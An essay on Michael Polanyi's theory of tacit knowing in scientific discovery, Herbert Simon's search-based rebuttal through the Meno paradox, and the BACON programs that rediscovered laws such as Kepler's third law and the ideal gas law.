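# Michael Polanyi's account of scientific discovery and the debate over automating science

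## Polanyi's account of how scientists make discoveries, 1946–1966

Michael Polanyi (1891–1976) was a Hungarian-born physical chemist who became a philosopher. He held that scientists find their problems and solutions by relying on knowledge they cannot put into words, and that no set of explicit rules could replace this knowledge. Herbert Simon, an American economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, disagreed. He thought discovery was a kind of search, guided by rules that a programmer can write down, and from the 1970s he and his colleagues wrote programs to prove it. The disagreement has become practical now that AI systems carry out research projects with little human direction.

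Polanyi came to philosophy late, after a career in science. As Holton recounts in *Michael Polanyi and the History of Science* (1992), he qualified as a physician in Budapest, took a doctorate in chemistry with a thesis that Einstein had looked over and liked, and worked in Berlin until the Nazis took power in 1933. He then held a chair of physical chemistry at Manchester until 1948, when he exchanged it for one in social studies. A visit to Moscow in 1935, where the Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin defended the central planning of research, had convinced him that no one could direct science from outside. At home his opponents were the logical positivists, who wanted to base science on observation and logic alone. Polanyi's subject was how scientists arrive at their theories. Hans Reichenbach, one of the positivists, wrote that philosophers need not care about this and should analyse how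 scientists justify a finished theory.

### From measurements to a law

In *Science and Reality*, the shortened text of a 1946 lecture, Polanyi asked whether someone could derive a law of nature from a list of measurements by applying definite operations. He answered that nobody could, because infinitely many functions fit the measurements, even if the person already knows which quantities depend on which. If a curve f(x) passes through the data at x₁, …, xₙ, then so does f(x) + c(x)·(x − x₁)…(x − xₙ) for any well-behaved function c(x). These curves give different values for the next measurement, but taking that measurement still leaves infinitely many curves that fit all the data.

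Polanyi was right that data alone do not determine a law. But a rule might use more than the data, for instance by trying simple functions before complicated ones. Polanyi addressed that possibility only with the historical remark that nobody had yet laid down a definite rule for recognising the function that expresses a natural law.

Polanyi thought scientists reason more like someone woken at night by rummaging in the next room. The noise could be the wind or a rat, but after hearing something like a footstep, the person decides it is a burglar and gets up to check. The burglar theory implies no fixed list of further observations, because a real burglar can reveal himself in countless ways, and Polanyi took scientific theories to be about real things in the same sense. But everyone already knows that burglars exist, whereas a new theory proposes something nobody has encountered before,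 which makes it harder to explain how anyone could guess at it.

### Tacit knowing

Polanyi answered that people do something similar whenever they see. A person recognises the shape of an egg at a glance, but might labour for years to find that shape from a table of coordinates for its surface, a feat Polanyi compared to the discovery of the Copernican system. Twenty years later, Polanyi (1966) developed the comparison into a theory in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*.

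When someone moves a hand in front of their face, the image in the eye keeps changing in size, shape and colour, yet the hand looks the same. This is because the viewer also takes account of many other clues, such as objects at the edge of the visual field, the tension of the eye muscles and signals from the balance organ of the inner ear. Some of these clues are impossible to feel, and others are things the viewer could look at but doesn't. A finger seen through a pinhole in a sheet of paper seems to swell as it comes closer, because the paper hides the surroundings that normally keep its apparent size steady.

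Polanyi called awareness of the clues *subsidiary* and awareness of the finger *focal*. The viewer attends *from* the clues *to* the finger, and Polanyi called the act of joining them *tacit knowing*. Shifting attention back to the clues tends to spoil it. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can paralyse himself, and a word loses its meaning when someone keeps repeating it and listening to its sound.

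People cannot state much of what they know subsidiarily. Most of us can pick out a familiar face among a million but cannot say how. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) added evidence from police work. British detectives assembled likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, but these likenesses served at best as one clue among others. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice, Gold, and recognised him only from a film of Gold walking about.

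Cycling is the other standard example. A cyclist stays upright without knowing how, or with an entirely wrong idea of how. Polanyi explained that to correct a lean of angle a at speed v, the rider steers into the lean along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/a, but nobody learns to ride by memorising this rule.

Polanyi argued that the teaching of such skills does not show that anyone can put them into words. A teacher's words always leave a gap, which the pupil closes by his own effort, and the pupil then knows the skill but cannot put it into words either. Polanyi granted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill. But the performer could carry out those acts before anyone studied them, and practising them separately does not teach the knack of combining them.

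In Polanyi's account, discovery has the same structure as perception and differs from it only in "range and degree". An adult sees with almost no effort, while a discovery may take years and exceptional gifts, but in both cases a person integrates clues into a coherent whole by steps he could not list. Polanyi quoted the Victorian philosopher William Whewell, who wrote, with Kepler's elliptical orbits in mind, that facts look different once someone has found the right conception. The astronomer, who used to focus on the observations themselves, now relies on them as clues to the orbit.

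Polanyi turned for experimental support to the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who published their results in 1949 and 1951. They briefly showed a subject nonsense syllables and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subject soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of these syllables appeared, but could not identify them when questioned. Lazarus called this *subception*. The psychologist Eriksen challenged the finding in 1956, and Lazarus defended it the same year. According to Polanyi, Eriksen then surveyed the field in 1960 and accepted the experiments as evidence of subception. Meanwhile, Hefferline and his collaborators found that people could learn to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. The experimenters could detect the twitch only by amplifying its electrical signal a million times.

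Psychologists described subception as learning without awareness. Polanyi reasoned that discovery is just learning from nature, so there must also be discovery without awareness. He wrote that he relied so much on subception only because he had already established the structure of tacit knowing from richer evidence, and he admitted in 1962 that the subception studies covered only a narrow range of cases.

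The caution was justified, because although a person can evidently know something he cannot state, someone else may be able to state it. Lazarus and McCleary could have written down the pairing their subjects learned, since they had devised it, and Polanyi himself supplied the formula for cycling. These examples cannot show whether a scientist's sense of a hidden pattern follows a rule he does not know or is something no rule could reproduce.

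### The stages of a discovery

In *Problem Solving* (1957), Polanyi followed a discovery from beginning to end, starting with the recognition of a problem. He argued that seeing a good problem is already a discovery, because the scientist is guessing that there is something hidden to find, and the guess can be wrong. A scientist who chooses a problem is also betting on its difficulty, on his own abilities and on whether the answer will be worth what it takes to find.

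For the rest of his account, Polanyi borrowed four stages that the mathematician Henri Poincaré had noticed in his own work: preparation, incubation, illumination and verification. Polanyi thought that Wolfgang Köhler's experiments with chimpanzees showed the same stages in a simpler form. An ape with bananas out of reach beyond its cage sat unusually still and surveyed the scene (preparation), instead of wasting its strength grabbing at them or giving up. Another ape tried several makeshift tools, failed with all of them and went off to play with a companion for about ten minutes. Then a shout made it look round, and it saw a stick attached to the roof of the cage and went for it at once. The problem had stayed with the ape during the game (incubation), and the idea came suddenly (illumination). Verification is putting the idea into practice, which may fail.

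A human mathematician has more resources. Leaning on George Polya's studies of mathematical problem solving, Polanyi described preparation as two operations that go on together: the solver keeps rewriting the problem in new symbols, in the hope that some suggestive aspect will show, and searches his memory for a similar problem with a known solution. Neither gets him far without a sense of growing warmer, like the feeling that a forgotten name is on the tip of one's tongue. Polanyi called this sense *foreknowledge*. It biases the solver's guesses, so that their chance of success, which would otherwise be nil, becomes high enough to rely on. (How anyone can look for what he does not yet know is the old puzzle of Plato's *Meno*.)

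The mathematician does the work of preparation and verification, mostly with pencil and paper, but illumination happens to him. Polanyi called the distance that illumination covers the *logical gap*. He argued that a discovery is irreversible, because an animal that has solved a problem can never be puzzled by it again. A procedure that follows definite rules is reversible, in the sense that one can trace it back to its beginning and repeat it any number of times, like a sum in arithmetic. He concluded that a solution reached by following definite rules is not a discovery. He observed that patent courts make much the same distinction when they ask whether an invention was unexpected or only applied the known rules of the art.

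This argument is weaker than it looks, because it compares an irreversible change in the solver with a reversible procedure. A pupil who gets an answer by long division cannot go back to not knowing it either, so the contrast does not separate insight from rule-following. Without it, Polanyi's position seems to rest on a definition under which a result is not a discovery if a rule produced it. By that definition, a program that found a new law of physics by explicit steps would not have made a discovery, however good the law was.

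His more substantial point was that systematic search is hopelessly slow for most problems. One can find a mislaid pen by searching the flat inch by inch, and could in principle solve a chess problem by trying every combination of moves, without crossing a logical gap. But Polanyi cited a calculation by Alan Turing, with whom he had argued about minds and machines in 1949, that a common sliding-square puzzle has 20,922,789,888,000 arrangements. Inspecting one a minute, day and night, would take about 40 million years (Polanyi gives 4 million, apparently a slip). People nevertheless solve puzzles of this kind, so something narrows their search. Polanyi called this foreknowledge, a term that describes what it achieves but explains very little about how it works.

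The happy thought comes with a feeling of certainty, but it still needs testing, and here too Polanyi saw no rule that a scientist could ultimately trust. He said in 1946 that he knew of statements that had passed the best tests available (repeatable results, agreement between independent methods, successful predictions) and later turned out false. Scientists also do not always abandon a theory when evidence contradicts it. Chemists kept the periodic table although argon and potassium are in the wrong order by atomic weight, and Einstein upheld his quantum theory of light for twenty years although it conflicted with the evidence of diffraction. Polanyi remarked that in his own laboratory he found the laws of nature "formally contradicted at every hour". He attributed the contradictions to experimental error, knowing that he might one day explain away a great discovery.

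### Heuristic passion

In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), his main book, Polanyi argued that *heuristic passion* keeps a scientist at work through months of failure. Rutledge's *"Conquer or Die"?* quotes his claim that we cross the logical gap "by relying on the unspecifiable impulse of our heuristic passion". When Pavlov's pupils asked in jest how to become a Pavlov, he told them to get up with their problem, breakfast with it and dream about it. Polanyi meant more than obsessive hard work. He thought a solver also has to believe that a solution exists before he has grounds for any particular one, and that his useful guesses come from this belief.

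Gulick's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* lists two other intellectual passions, the selective and the persuasive. Scientists use selective passion to pick out the few facts that matter to science. In a passage of *Personal Knowledge* that the encyclopedia INTERS reprints as *On the Intellectual Passion in Scientific Research* (1958), Polanyi gives the example of the "sacred fury" with which Kepler announced his third law of planetary motion. Kepler was asserting that the law was of immense scientific interest, and Polanyi counted that assertion as part of science, along with the law itself. Without such feelings, Polanyi wrote, inquiry would spread out into "a desert of trivialities".

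Persuasive passion arises when the discoverer faces colleagues who think in another framework. A logical gap also separates the two sides, so he cannot win them over by argument alone, and their disbelief weakens his own confidence. "Our vision must conquer or die," Polanyi wrote. Selective passion can appraise a finished result and persuasive passion needs one to defend, but heuristic passion has to operate before there is a result. The case against discovery by rule therefore relies heavily on heuristic passion.

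### Machines that learn by trial

Polanyi knew of proposals for machines that learn. In 1957 he mentioned a model from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, in which a machine makes random trials and keeps whichever "habit" succeeds. He said he would disregard it, and his reason is clear from an experiment he described alongside it. Guthrie and Horton put cats in a cage that opened when the animal touched a small pole. Cats that touched the pole by accident soon repeated the movement exactly, but the cage had given them no intelligible problem, and they showed no clear understanding of how they had got out. Polanyi thought that intelligent problem solving starts from a grasp of the problem, and that random guesses would be "hopelessly inept". This is a fair objection to random trials, but it does not apply to a machine that has some way of favouring better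 guesses over worse ones.

Polanyi's 1966 argument was broader. Cybernetics, he wrote, assumes that mental processes consist of operations that an observer can identify explicitly and a computer could therefore reproduce. He argued that we instead recognise another mind tacitly, by dwelling in many particulars of behaviour that we cannot put into words, much as we recognise a face. He added that nobody should credit a machine with thinking or feeling, even if its "outward actions" perfectly matched those of a mind. Taken literally, this does not rule out a machine that works out a new law and writes the paper announcing it, since both are outward actions, or at least end in them. The argument bears only on whether to call what the machine did thinking.

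### True discovery and plausible error

The philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum objected that Polanyi had not explained discovery at all. Their quarrel, which Jha reconstructs in *Michael Polanyi's Integrative Philosophy* (1995), began over Einstein. Textbooks presented special relativity as a response to the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which had failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the supposed medium of light waves. Polanyi claimed that Einstein had intuited the theory before he heard of the experiment, and in 1953 he had a physicist at Princeton ask Einstein about it. Einstein reportedly replied that he had read about the experiment before he published, but that it had played no role in the foundation of the theory. Holton, who later spent most of a year on the documents, judged Polanyi broadly right, though wrong to speak of "pure speculation", since Einstein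 had also drawn on well-established nineteenth-century experiments.

Grünbaum's deeper objection did not depend on what Einstein had read. It was that if clues are fallible as well as unspecifiable, nothing in Polanyi's account distinguishes a scientist with a true idea from one with what Grünbaum called a "plausible and cherished but abortive speculation". Both scientists are convinced and sense that the clues hang together, but neither can specify them. Grünbaum concluded that Polanyi had described only the psychology of putting forward speculations.

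Polanyi never claimed that scientists could tell right guesses from wrong ones by the feeling of insight. In 1946 he called intuition "always imperfect" and allowed that it could produce completely wrong guesses. He also compared it to extra-sensory perception, which he believed J. B. Rhine had established in 1934; later experimenters could not reproduce Rhine's results, and the comparison does not help his case. His description in 1966 was more modest: "a work-a-day skill for scientific guessing", with a chance of guessing right. Such a skill can be real even if it often fails, provided it does better than chance. He noted that a passer-by brought in from the street to run a laboratory would soon show what guessing is like without it. Independent discoveries also impressed him. Heisenberg and Schrödinger arrived at quantum mechanics almost simultaneously, in such different forms that physicists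 first thought the two theories conflicted, and Polanyi inferred that both men had sensed the same hidden reality. He may have been right, but shared training and the same puzzling results would explain much of such coincidences.

Sorting true guesses from false ones comes later, and other scientists do much of it. A discoverer puts forward his claim with what Polanyi called *universal intent*, holding it true for everyone and taking responsibility for it. His colleagues then judge it by their shared sense of what is plausible. In his published reply to Grünbaum, which Jha quotes at length, Polanyi stressed that even the most original scientist takes part of an existing framework for granted, so the guesses are never free of the discipline's control. Jha, though sympathetic, finds that Polanyi wrote a lot about how problems arise but little about verification. Holton complains that Polanyi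 never quite admitted that such intimations are wrong more often than not.

Both criticisms seem fair. Polanyi can say without contradiction that no mark of truth is available at the moment of insight, but he gave no idea how often trained intuition succeeds. The colleagues he appeals to also rely on the same fallible, unstated sense of plausibility as the discoverer. Polanyi knew from experience that colleagues could be wrong. When he presented a theory of his own at a meeting in Berlin, the participants, Einstein among them, rejected it, and more than a decade passed before his views began to gain acceptance.

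## Polanyi's answer to the Meno paradox and the replies of Bradie and Simon, 1966–1976

Polanyi's examples of faces and bicycles left open whether scientists need knowledge that nobody can put into words. In the 1960s he found an argument that seemed to show they do: if people could state everything they know, nobody could have a scientific problem. He took it from Plato's *Meno* and first used it in lectures at Yale in 1962, but Mullins recounts in *An Introduction to the Wesleyan Lectures* that Polanyi lacked confidence in his own solution to the paradox until 1965.

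### The paradox

In the dialogue, Socrates and a young aristocrat called Meno try to say what virtue is. After several failures, Meno asks how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is. Socrates restates the question as a dilemma. Someone who already knows the answer has nothing to look for, while someone who does not know it has no idea what to look for and would not recognise the answer if he found it. Fordham University's *Meno’s Paradox* gives the example of someone who has no idea what a chiliagon is. Even if he came across the right definition, he could not tell whether a chiliagon has a thousand angles or a thousand and one.

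Socrates replied that the soul learned everything in earlier lives, so inquiry is really remembering. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi remarked that hardly anyone had accepted this theory and that nobody had offered another solution. He then argued as follows:

1. If people could clearly state everything they know, nobody could know a problem or look for its solution.
2. People do know problems, and they make discoveries by solving them.
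3. So people know things, including important things, that they cannot tell.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and nobody doubts the second. The argument therefore depends on the first, which Polanyi supports only with Plato's dilemma.

Polanyi saw that the dilemma assumes a person either knows a thing completely or does not know it at all. In *Commitment to Science* (1964), a lecture at Duke University, he said that the idea of a problem is contradictory only if we think of knowledge as having "a determinate content". He described a problem as the partial comprehension of something, together with an appetite for the rest.

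That seems right, but partial knowledge need not be tacit. A detective who has a burglar's fingerprint can state exactly what he knows about the burglar, even though he hasn't found the burglar yet. Aristotle had already escaped the paradox in a similar way, so Polanyi was wrong that nobody had tried. Aristotle pointed out that someone can know that the angles of every triangle add up to two right angles without knowing this of a particular triangle he has never seen. According to *Meno's Paradox in Context* (2014), the philosopher Gail Fine thinks that true beliefs about the thing sought are enough to escape the paradox, and people can usually state their beliefs. The paradox therefore does not prove that tacit knowledge exists. Scientists' partial knowledge may still often be tacit, but Polanyi has to show that separately.

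### Foreknowledge and the slope of coherence

Polanyi thought that foreknowledge explains how a scientist can recognise a good problem, sense that he is approaching the solution, and anticipate that a discovery will have consequences nobody can yet name. He illustrated the last ability with the Copernicans, in a passage quoted by Turner (1989) in *Tacit Knowledge and the Problem of Computer Modelling Cognitive Processes in Science*. For 140 years before Newton proved the point, they "passionately maintained" that the sun-centred system was true and not just a convenient way of computing the planets' positions. Polanyi inferred that they must have had some foreknowledge of what Newton would find.

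The Copernican example supports Polanyi less than it first appears to, because the Copernicans had reasons they could state. Their system fixed the order and relative distances of the planets, and from 1610 Galileo's telescope showed Venus passing through phases that Ptolemy's earth-centred system could not produce. The example was also picked because the believers turned out to be right, so it cannot show that they knew this beforehand. Passionate belief was a poor guide. Kepler was convinced that the five regular solids, nested inside one another, determined the spacing of the six known planets, and he was wrong.

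Polanyi gave a fuller answer in *The Creative Imagination* (1966), first delivered as a lecture in August 1965. He argued that a scientist can search without knowing what he is looking for, because "the gradient of deepening coherence tells us where to start" (quoted in Meek, *Contact with Reality*, 2017). The gradient also shows him which way to turn and when to stop. Polanyi compared this to feeling the pull of a heavy weight on a steep slope. His main example was Einstein, who from the age of sixteen wondered whether a fast enough ship could overtake the light of its own lamp. Einstein later said that through all his years of work on relativity he had "a feeling of direction", which he found very hard to express in words.

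Polanyi now described discovery as two moves, roughly matching his earlier stages of preparation and illumination. First, the scientist deliberately uses his imagination to strive for a goal he cannot yet reach, as a learner keeps trying to ride a bicycle before he has the skill. An idea then comes to him through intuition, in response to this effort.

The slope improves on the paradox because it gives foreknowledge a definite function, ranking the possible next steps. It also brings Polanyi closer to his opponents than he may have realised. Researchers in artificial intelligence were already writing programs that scored each possible move and gave priority to those with higher scores. The two sides differ over whether anyone could write down the measure of coherence that a scientist uses.

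### Looking for a number

Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, argued that one can defeat the paradox without mentioning tacit knowing. He argued that a person can know what he is looking for and still have a problem. His example, as Turner reports it, was a mathematician trying to refute Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The mathematician can describe his target precisely, since any even number above 2 that no two primes add up to would do, and yet finding such a number is a real problem.

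Simon generalised the example two years later in *Bradie on Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* (1976). He argued that a person has a well-posed problem if they have one procedure for generating candidate solutions and another for testing them. A person can have both procedures without knowing the answer. Simon had used the idea before, borrowing the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of a solution as the object that satisfies a given test.

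The generator counts upwards through the even numbers, starting with 4, 6, 8 and 10. The test subtracts each prime in turn, up to half the candidate, and checks whether the remainder is prime. Since 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5 and 10 = 3 + 7, none of these refutes Goldbach. For 98, subtracting 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 leaves 96, 95, 93, 91, 87, 85 and 81, none of them prime, but subtracting 19 leaves 79, which is prime. If 19 and the seven remaining primes up to 49 had also failed, the mathematician would have found a counterexample. The odd number 11 does fail the test. Subtracting 2, 3 and 5 leaves 9, 8 and 6, so 11 is not the sum of two primes. An even number with the same result would refute the conjecture.

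Nobody has found a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. By 2013 Tomás Oliveira e Silva and his colleagues had checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, and in November 2026 Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, still described the answer as unknown. If the conjecture is true, the search will never end, because no number of failures can prove that there is no counterexample. To prove the conjecture, a mathematician needs a different generator that produces candidate proofs and a test that checks each step. Theorem-proving programs now work this way.

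Turner suggests that Polanyi could have replied that an insoluble problem is not a problem. The reply would not have helped him for long, because other examples of the same kind have solutions. In 1769 Leonhard Euler made a conjecture which implies that four positive fifth powers never add up to another fifth power. In 1966, the year of *The Tacit Dimension*, L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin published a counterexample that they had found by computer:

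27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

They had known precisely what they were looking for, and they had had a problem all the same.

Polanyi could have drawn a better reply from his 1964 lecture. There he granted that one can solve some problems "by merely surveying all possible solutions", such as mapping a country by triangulation or photographing the heavens. He called such work dull and sterile, and said it "presents no problems to torment us". He would presumably have said the same of a computer searching through fifth powers. But that reply changes the meaning of "problem". When he introduced the paradox in *The Tacit Dimension*, he asked how one can see "any problem, let alone a good and original problem". If explicit knowledge is enough for dull problems, his first premise is false.

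Simon's answer to the paradox therefore succeeds. It explains how someone can have a problem, and how he will recognise the solution if he has a test that anyone could carry out. Mathematicians often have such a test. An experimental scientist is in a harder position because he wants a formula that fits both the measurements he has made and those he has not. He can check a formula against the measurements he has made, but as Polanyi had argued in 1946, infinitely many formulas fit any set of measurements.

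### What guides the search

Even with a perfect test, a scientist needs some reason to try one candidate before another. Simon answered that heuristics guide the search. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that someone can state and that makes success more likely without guaranteeing it.

Simon had explained the value of such guidance in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) with the example of a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries the 100¹⁰ combinations blindly should expect to need about 50 billion billion attempts. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks faintly at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, trying an average of 50 settings on each, and needs only about 500 attempts.

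The click guides the burglar's search as Polanyi's sense of growing warmer guides the scientist's, and there is nothing mysterious about it. Chuma and colleagues quote a 1976 remark by Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell that, in programs that search selectively, there is "no mystery where the information that guided the search came from". That information came from the task. But the burglar knows beforehand that a click means a correct setting, whereas a scientist often has to find out which features of his results indicate progress.

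Simon addressed part of this difficulty in *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* (1973), arguing against Karl Popper's view that logic applies to testing theories and that having the idea is a matter for psychology. Simon used the example of a row of letters beginning ABMCDMEFM. One could find the pattern by generating every possible pattern and comparing each with the row. A much quicker procedure first looks for a letter that recurs at regular intervals. It finds M in every third place, divides the row into threes, and then finds that the remaining letters run through the alphabet. Simon concluded that one can say which methods of discovery are better, and that a theory of which methods are better deserves to be called a logic of discovery.

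Simon separated finding a pattern from predicting that it will continue. The procedure describes the letters already on the page, and the next letter could be anything. This makes his claim easier to defend but leaves out something Polanyi wanted to explain. In his 1964 lecture, Polanyi argued that a scientist must be right about at least one in ten of the ideas he tests, or he will waste too much time to last long in his profession. Polanyi's figure was a guess, with no data behind it, but working scientists evidently do better than someone picking at random from all the formulas that fit. A preference for simple patterns would account for some of their success if the laws of nature tend to be simple, and a programmer can write that preference into a program.

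Simon thought that a scientist who simply sees the answer is recognizing something familiar. His evidence came from chess. He and William Chase reported in 1973 that a master who looked at a position from a real game for five seconds could put most of the pieces back on an empty board, whereas a beginner could replace only a few. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master lost almost all of his advantage. Masters have stored many thousands of familiar groupings of pieces, rather than having better memories in general, and recognizing a grouping brings a promising move to mind. The master cannot list the groupings, and the move seems to come from nowhere.

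This explains much of what Polanyi called tacit well. On this account, the expert cannot say how he knows, but a psychologist might be able to. But the random boards also show that recognition depends on the present case resembling past ones, and Polanyi was most interested in discoveries that resemble nothing before them. Simon could answer that even Einstein's question about the ship combined familiar things, such as moving ships, lamps and the speed of light. That seems plausible, but it does not explain why Einstein combined them and then stayed with the question for years.

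Polanyi's most difficult point for Simon is that scientists change their standards as they work. Copernicus objected to Ptolemy's system because its planets did not move steadily in circles. Kepler kept the sun at the centre but replaced the circles with ellipses. In *The Creative Imagination*, Polanyi described both men as following a sense of coherence but disagreeing about what coherence was. A program that scored theories by Copernicus's standard would have rated Kepler's ellipses worse than circles. Polanyi thought that scientists adopt a new standard without noticing, as part of the discovery, and can state it only afterwards.

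The change may not have been so deep. Polanyi himself says Kepler dropped the circles because they caused "meaningless complications", and Copernicus had also complained of incoherence. Perhaps both men wanted a simpler account of the same planets, and Kepler only gave up a mistaken belief about which accounts are simple. If so, a program with a sufficiently general measure of simplicity could have made the same change. Nobody had written such a program by 1976, and Simon's reply to Polanyi did not require one.

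### Which problems are worth choosing

Simon's reply begins after someone has decided to work on Goldbach's conjecture, but for Polanyi much of the skill lies in that decision. At Duke, he said people often suggested to him that a problem is just an observation that contradicts the accepted laws. He answered that inexplicable things turn up in laboratories all the time, and a scientist who pursued every one would spend his life on wild goose chases. But Becquerel discovered radioactivity and Röntgen X-rays by investigating fogged photographic plates that they could have dismissed as accidents.

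A problem must also be ripe. Chemists had long known about the reversed order of argon and potassium, but according to Polanyi, trying to explain it before Henry Moseley studied X-ray spectra would have been a waste of time. The problem must suit the scientist as well. Polanyi said that weighing all these things together was far beyond any explicit evaluation, since a person can attend to hardly more than ten objects at once. That may be true of people, but a computer can add up ten thousand considerations if someone tells it what they are and how much each one counts.

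Simon did not accept that the choice of a problem needs a theory of its own. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, he maintained that scientific discovery is just ordinary problem solving applied to science. On that view, scientists find problems the same way they find solutions, by producing candidates and testing them. In a 1973 paper on ill-structured problems, Simon described an architect who starts with only a vague idea of the house he wants and discovers most of the requirements while designing it. The example shows that a person can start work before he has a complete test for a solution, but it does not provide a test for whether a scientific problem is worth ten years of work.

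Polanyi's best example of how hard it is to see a problem came from his own time in Berlin. In 1923 Louis de Broglie proposed that matter behaves like waves. X-rays were known to produce diffraction patterns when passing through crystals, and an elementary calculation would have shown that electron beams should do the same. Yet Polanyi recalled that he and his colleagues were astonished when Walter Elsasser suggested this in 1925. Experimenters in America and Britain produced the patterns in 1927, and Clinton Davisson and G. P. Thomson later won the Nobel Prize for this work. Defenders of Simon can point out that the idea came from an analogy, and that "try what worked for similar things" is a rule one can state. But de Broglie's theory resembled many things in many ways, and it is easy to pick out the resemblance that mattered now that we know the answer.

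Polanyi also makes a more general point in the same lecture, that no rule applies itself. Someone who learns a driving manual by heart still has to learn to drive, and someone who tests numbers against Goldbach's conjecture has to understand what a prime is. This is as true of long division as of relativity, so a defender of Polanyi cannot use it to show that discovery in particular cannot be reduced to rules. The defender would do better to give up the argument from the *Meno* and hold that in the most original science nobody can write down beforehand what makes a problem promising or one idea more coherent than another. Because this is a claim about what people can do, Simon's side could refute it only by writing such rules down and making discoveries with them.

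## BACON and the programs that rediscovered scientific laws, 1977–1992

Polanyi died in February 1976, before these programs appeared. Pat Langley, then a graduate student at Simon's university, Carnegie Mellon, published the first version of BACON in 1977. He named it after Francis Bacon, who had hoped for a method of discovery that would hardly depend on talent. Langley, Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow extended the program over the next ten years and collected the results in a book, *Scientific Discovery* (1987).

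They wanted to find "a set of mechanisms that is sufficient to account for discovery", a phrase Downes quotes in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery* (1990). If a program gets from the data to the law by ordinary problem-solving steps, discovery needs no special faculty, whether or not the original discoverer took the same steps. The four also made a bolder claim, that their programs explain how real discoverers thought. Supporting that claim requires evidence about people as well as a working program.

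In *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981) gave a reason to look for Kepler's methods among the rules of thumb that people use on puzzles. An expert facing a familiar type of problem recognises it and applies a technique made for it, while a novice has to try things and back up when they fail. A scientist making a revolutionary discovery is working on a problem in which nobody is an expert yet, so he has to search as a novice does, with methods general enough to work anywhere. This seems right but incomplete, since Kepler also had a command of geometry and astronomy that no novice has.

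### Kepler's third law

BACON starts with a table of numbers. Its main rules, which Langley and Zytkow (1988) describe in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, are simple:

- If a quantity has the same value in every row, record it as a law.
- If two quantities rise together, work out their ratio.
- If one quantity rises as another falls, work out their product.

Each ratio or product becomes a new column, and the program applies the same rules to it.

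Kepler's third law, which he published in 1619, relates a planet's average distance from the sun, D, to the time it takes to orbit, P. The first version of BACON found the law from data for three invented planets, in an example that Heeffer reproduces in *Models of Scientific Discovery*.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
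| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

The distance D and the period P rise together, so the program forms the ratio D/P, which falls from 1 to 0.33. Because D/P falls as D rises, the program multiplies the two and gets D²/P, which takes the values 1, 2 and 3. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies these and gets D³/P², which is 1 for every planet. The cube of the distance is therefore proportional to the square of the period, which is Kepler's third law.

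BACON is a counterexample to Polanyi's 1946 claim that no definite operations lead from measurements to a law, though he was right that the data allow other laws. Heeffer points out that P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 3/5 also fits all three planets exactly. For a fourth planet at distance 16, it gives a period of 69, while Kepler's law gives 64. BACON never reaches this formula because its rules build laws out of ratios and products.

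The rules are in effect a guess about what form laws of nature take, and Heeffer suspects that the programmers chose them to find Kepler's law. Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983) report in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* that Kepler's law was indeed used to debug early versions, along with Ohm's law of electric current and Snell's law of refraction. But BACON later found Joseph Black's law of heat, which the programmers did not have in mind when they began, so the guess was a fairly good one.

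The four admitted that they had made up the planets to fit the law exactly. They later gave BACON.3 real distances, along with the angle s that each planet covers around the sun in a day (4.091 degrees for Mercury, 0.986 for the earth). It found that D³s² is about 0.97 for all six planets that Kepler knew. Since s is 360 divided by the period in days, this is the same law. Heeffer objects that Kepler's book contains no such table, but this hardly matters because anyone can convert periods into daily angles. A more important problem is that nobody on earth can measure an angle as seen from the sun, so whoever prepared those figures had to accept beforehand that the planets go round it.

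It is also unclear whether Kepler got the law from columns of figures. Bradshaw and colleagues call the discovery "pure Baconian induction", since no theory of the time dictated the law's form. Heeffer thinks Kepler started from proportions in geometry and music that he expected God to have used, then checked them against the observations. Kepler said he had worked on the data for seventeen years. He had the idea on 8 March 1618, rejected it after a faulty calculation, and came back to it on 15 May. He never explained where the idea came from, so neither side can prove its case.

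Qin and Simon, in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), tested whether ordinary people could find Kepler's third law from data alone. They recorded fourteen students looking for a law in numbers equivalent to Kepler's data. The columns had no meaningful labels, and nobody told the students where the numbers came from. Four students found that one quantity varies as the 3/2 power of the other, as Kepler had, and a fifth came very close.

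This is good evidence that the step from table to law takes neither genius nor knowledge of planets. But the students had a large advantage over Kepler. The experimenters had given them the right two columns and told them there was a law to find, which in Polanyi's terms supplied the belief that a solution exists.

### Hidden properties

When a law involves more than two quantities, BACON varies one at a time. In *The Search for Regularity*, Langley, Zytkow and colleagues (1984) gave BACON.6 data from 27 experiments on a gas, combining three amounts N, three temperatures T in degrees Celsius and three pressures P. With N = 1 and T = 10, the volume V is 2.36, 1.18 and 0.78 at pressures of 1000, 2000 and 3000, so PV stays at about 2355. At 20 degrees PV is about 2438, and at 30 degrees about 2521. It rises by 8.32 per degree, which gives PV = 8.32T + 2271. Doubling the amount of gas doubles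 both constants, so the full law is PV = 8.32N(T + 273). The program has no representation of the idea that −273 °C is absolute zero.

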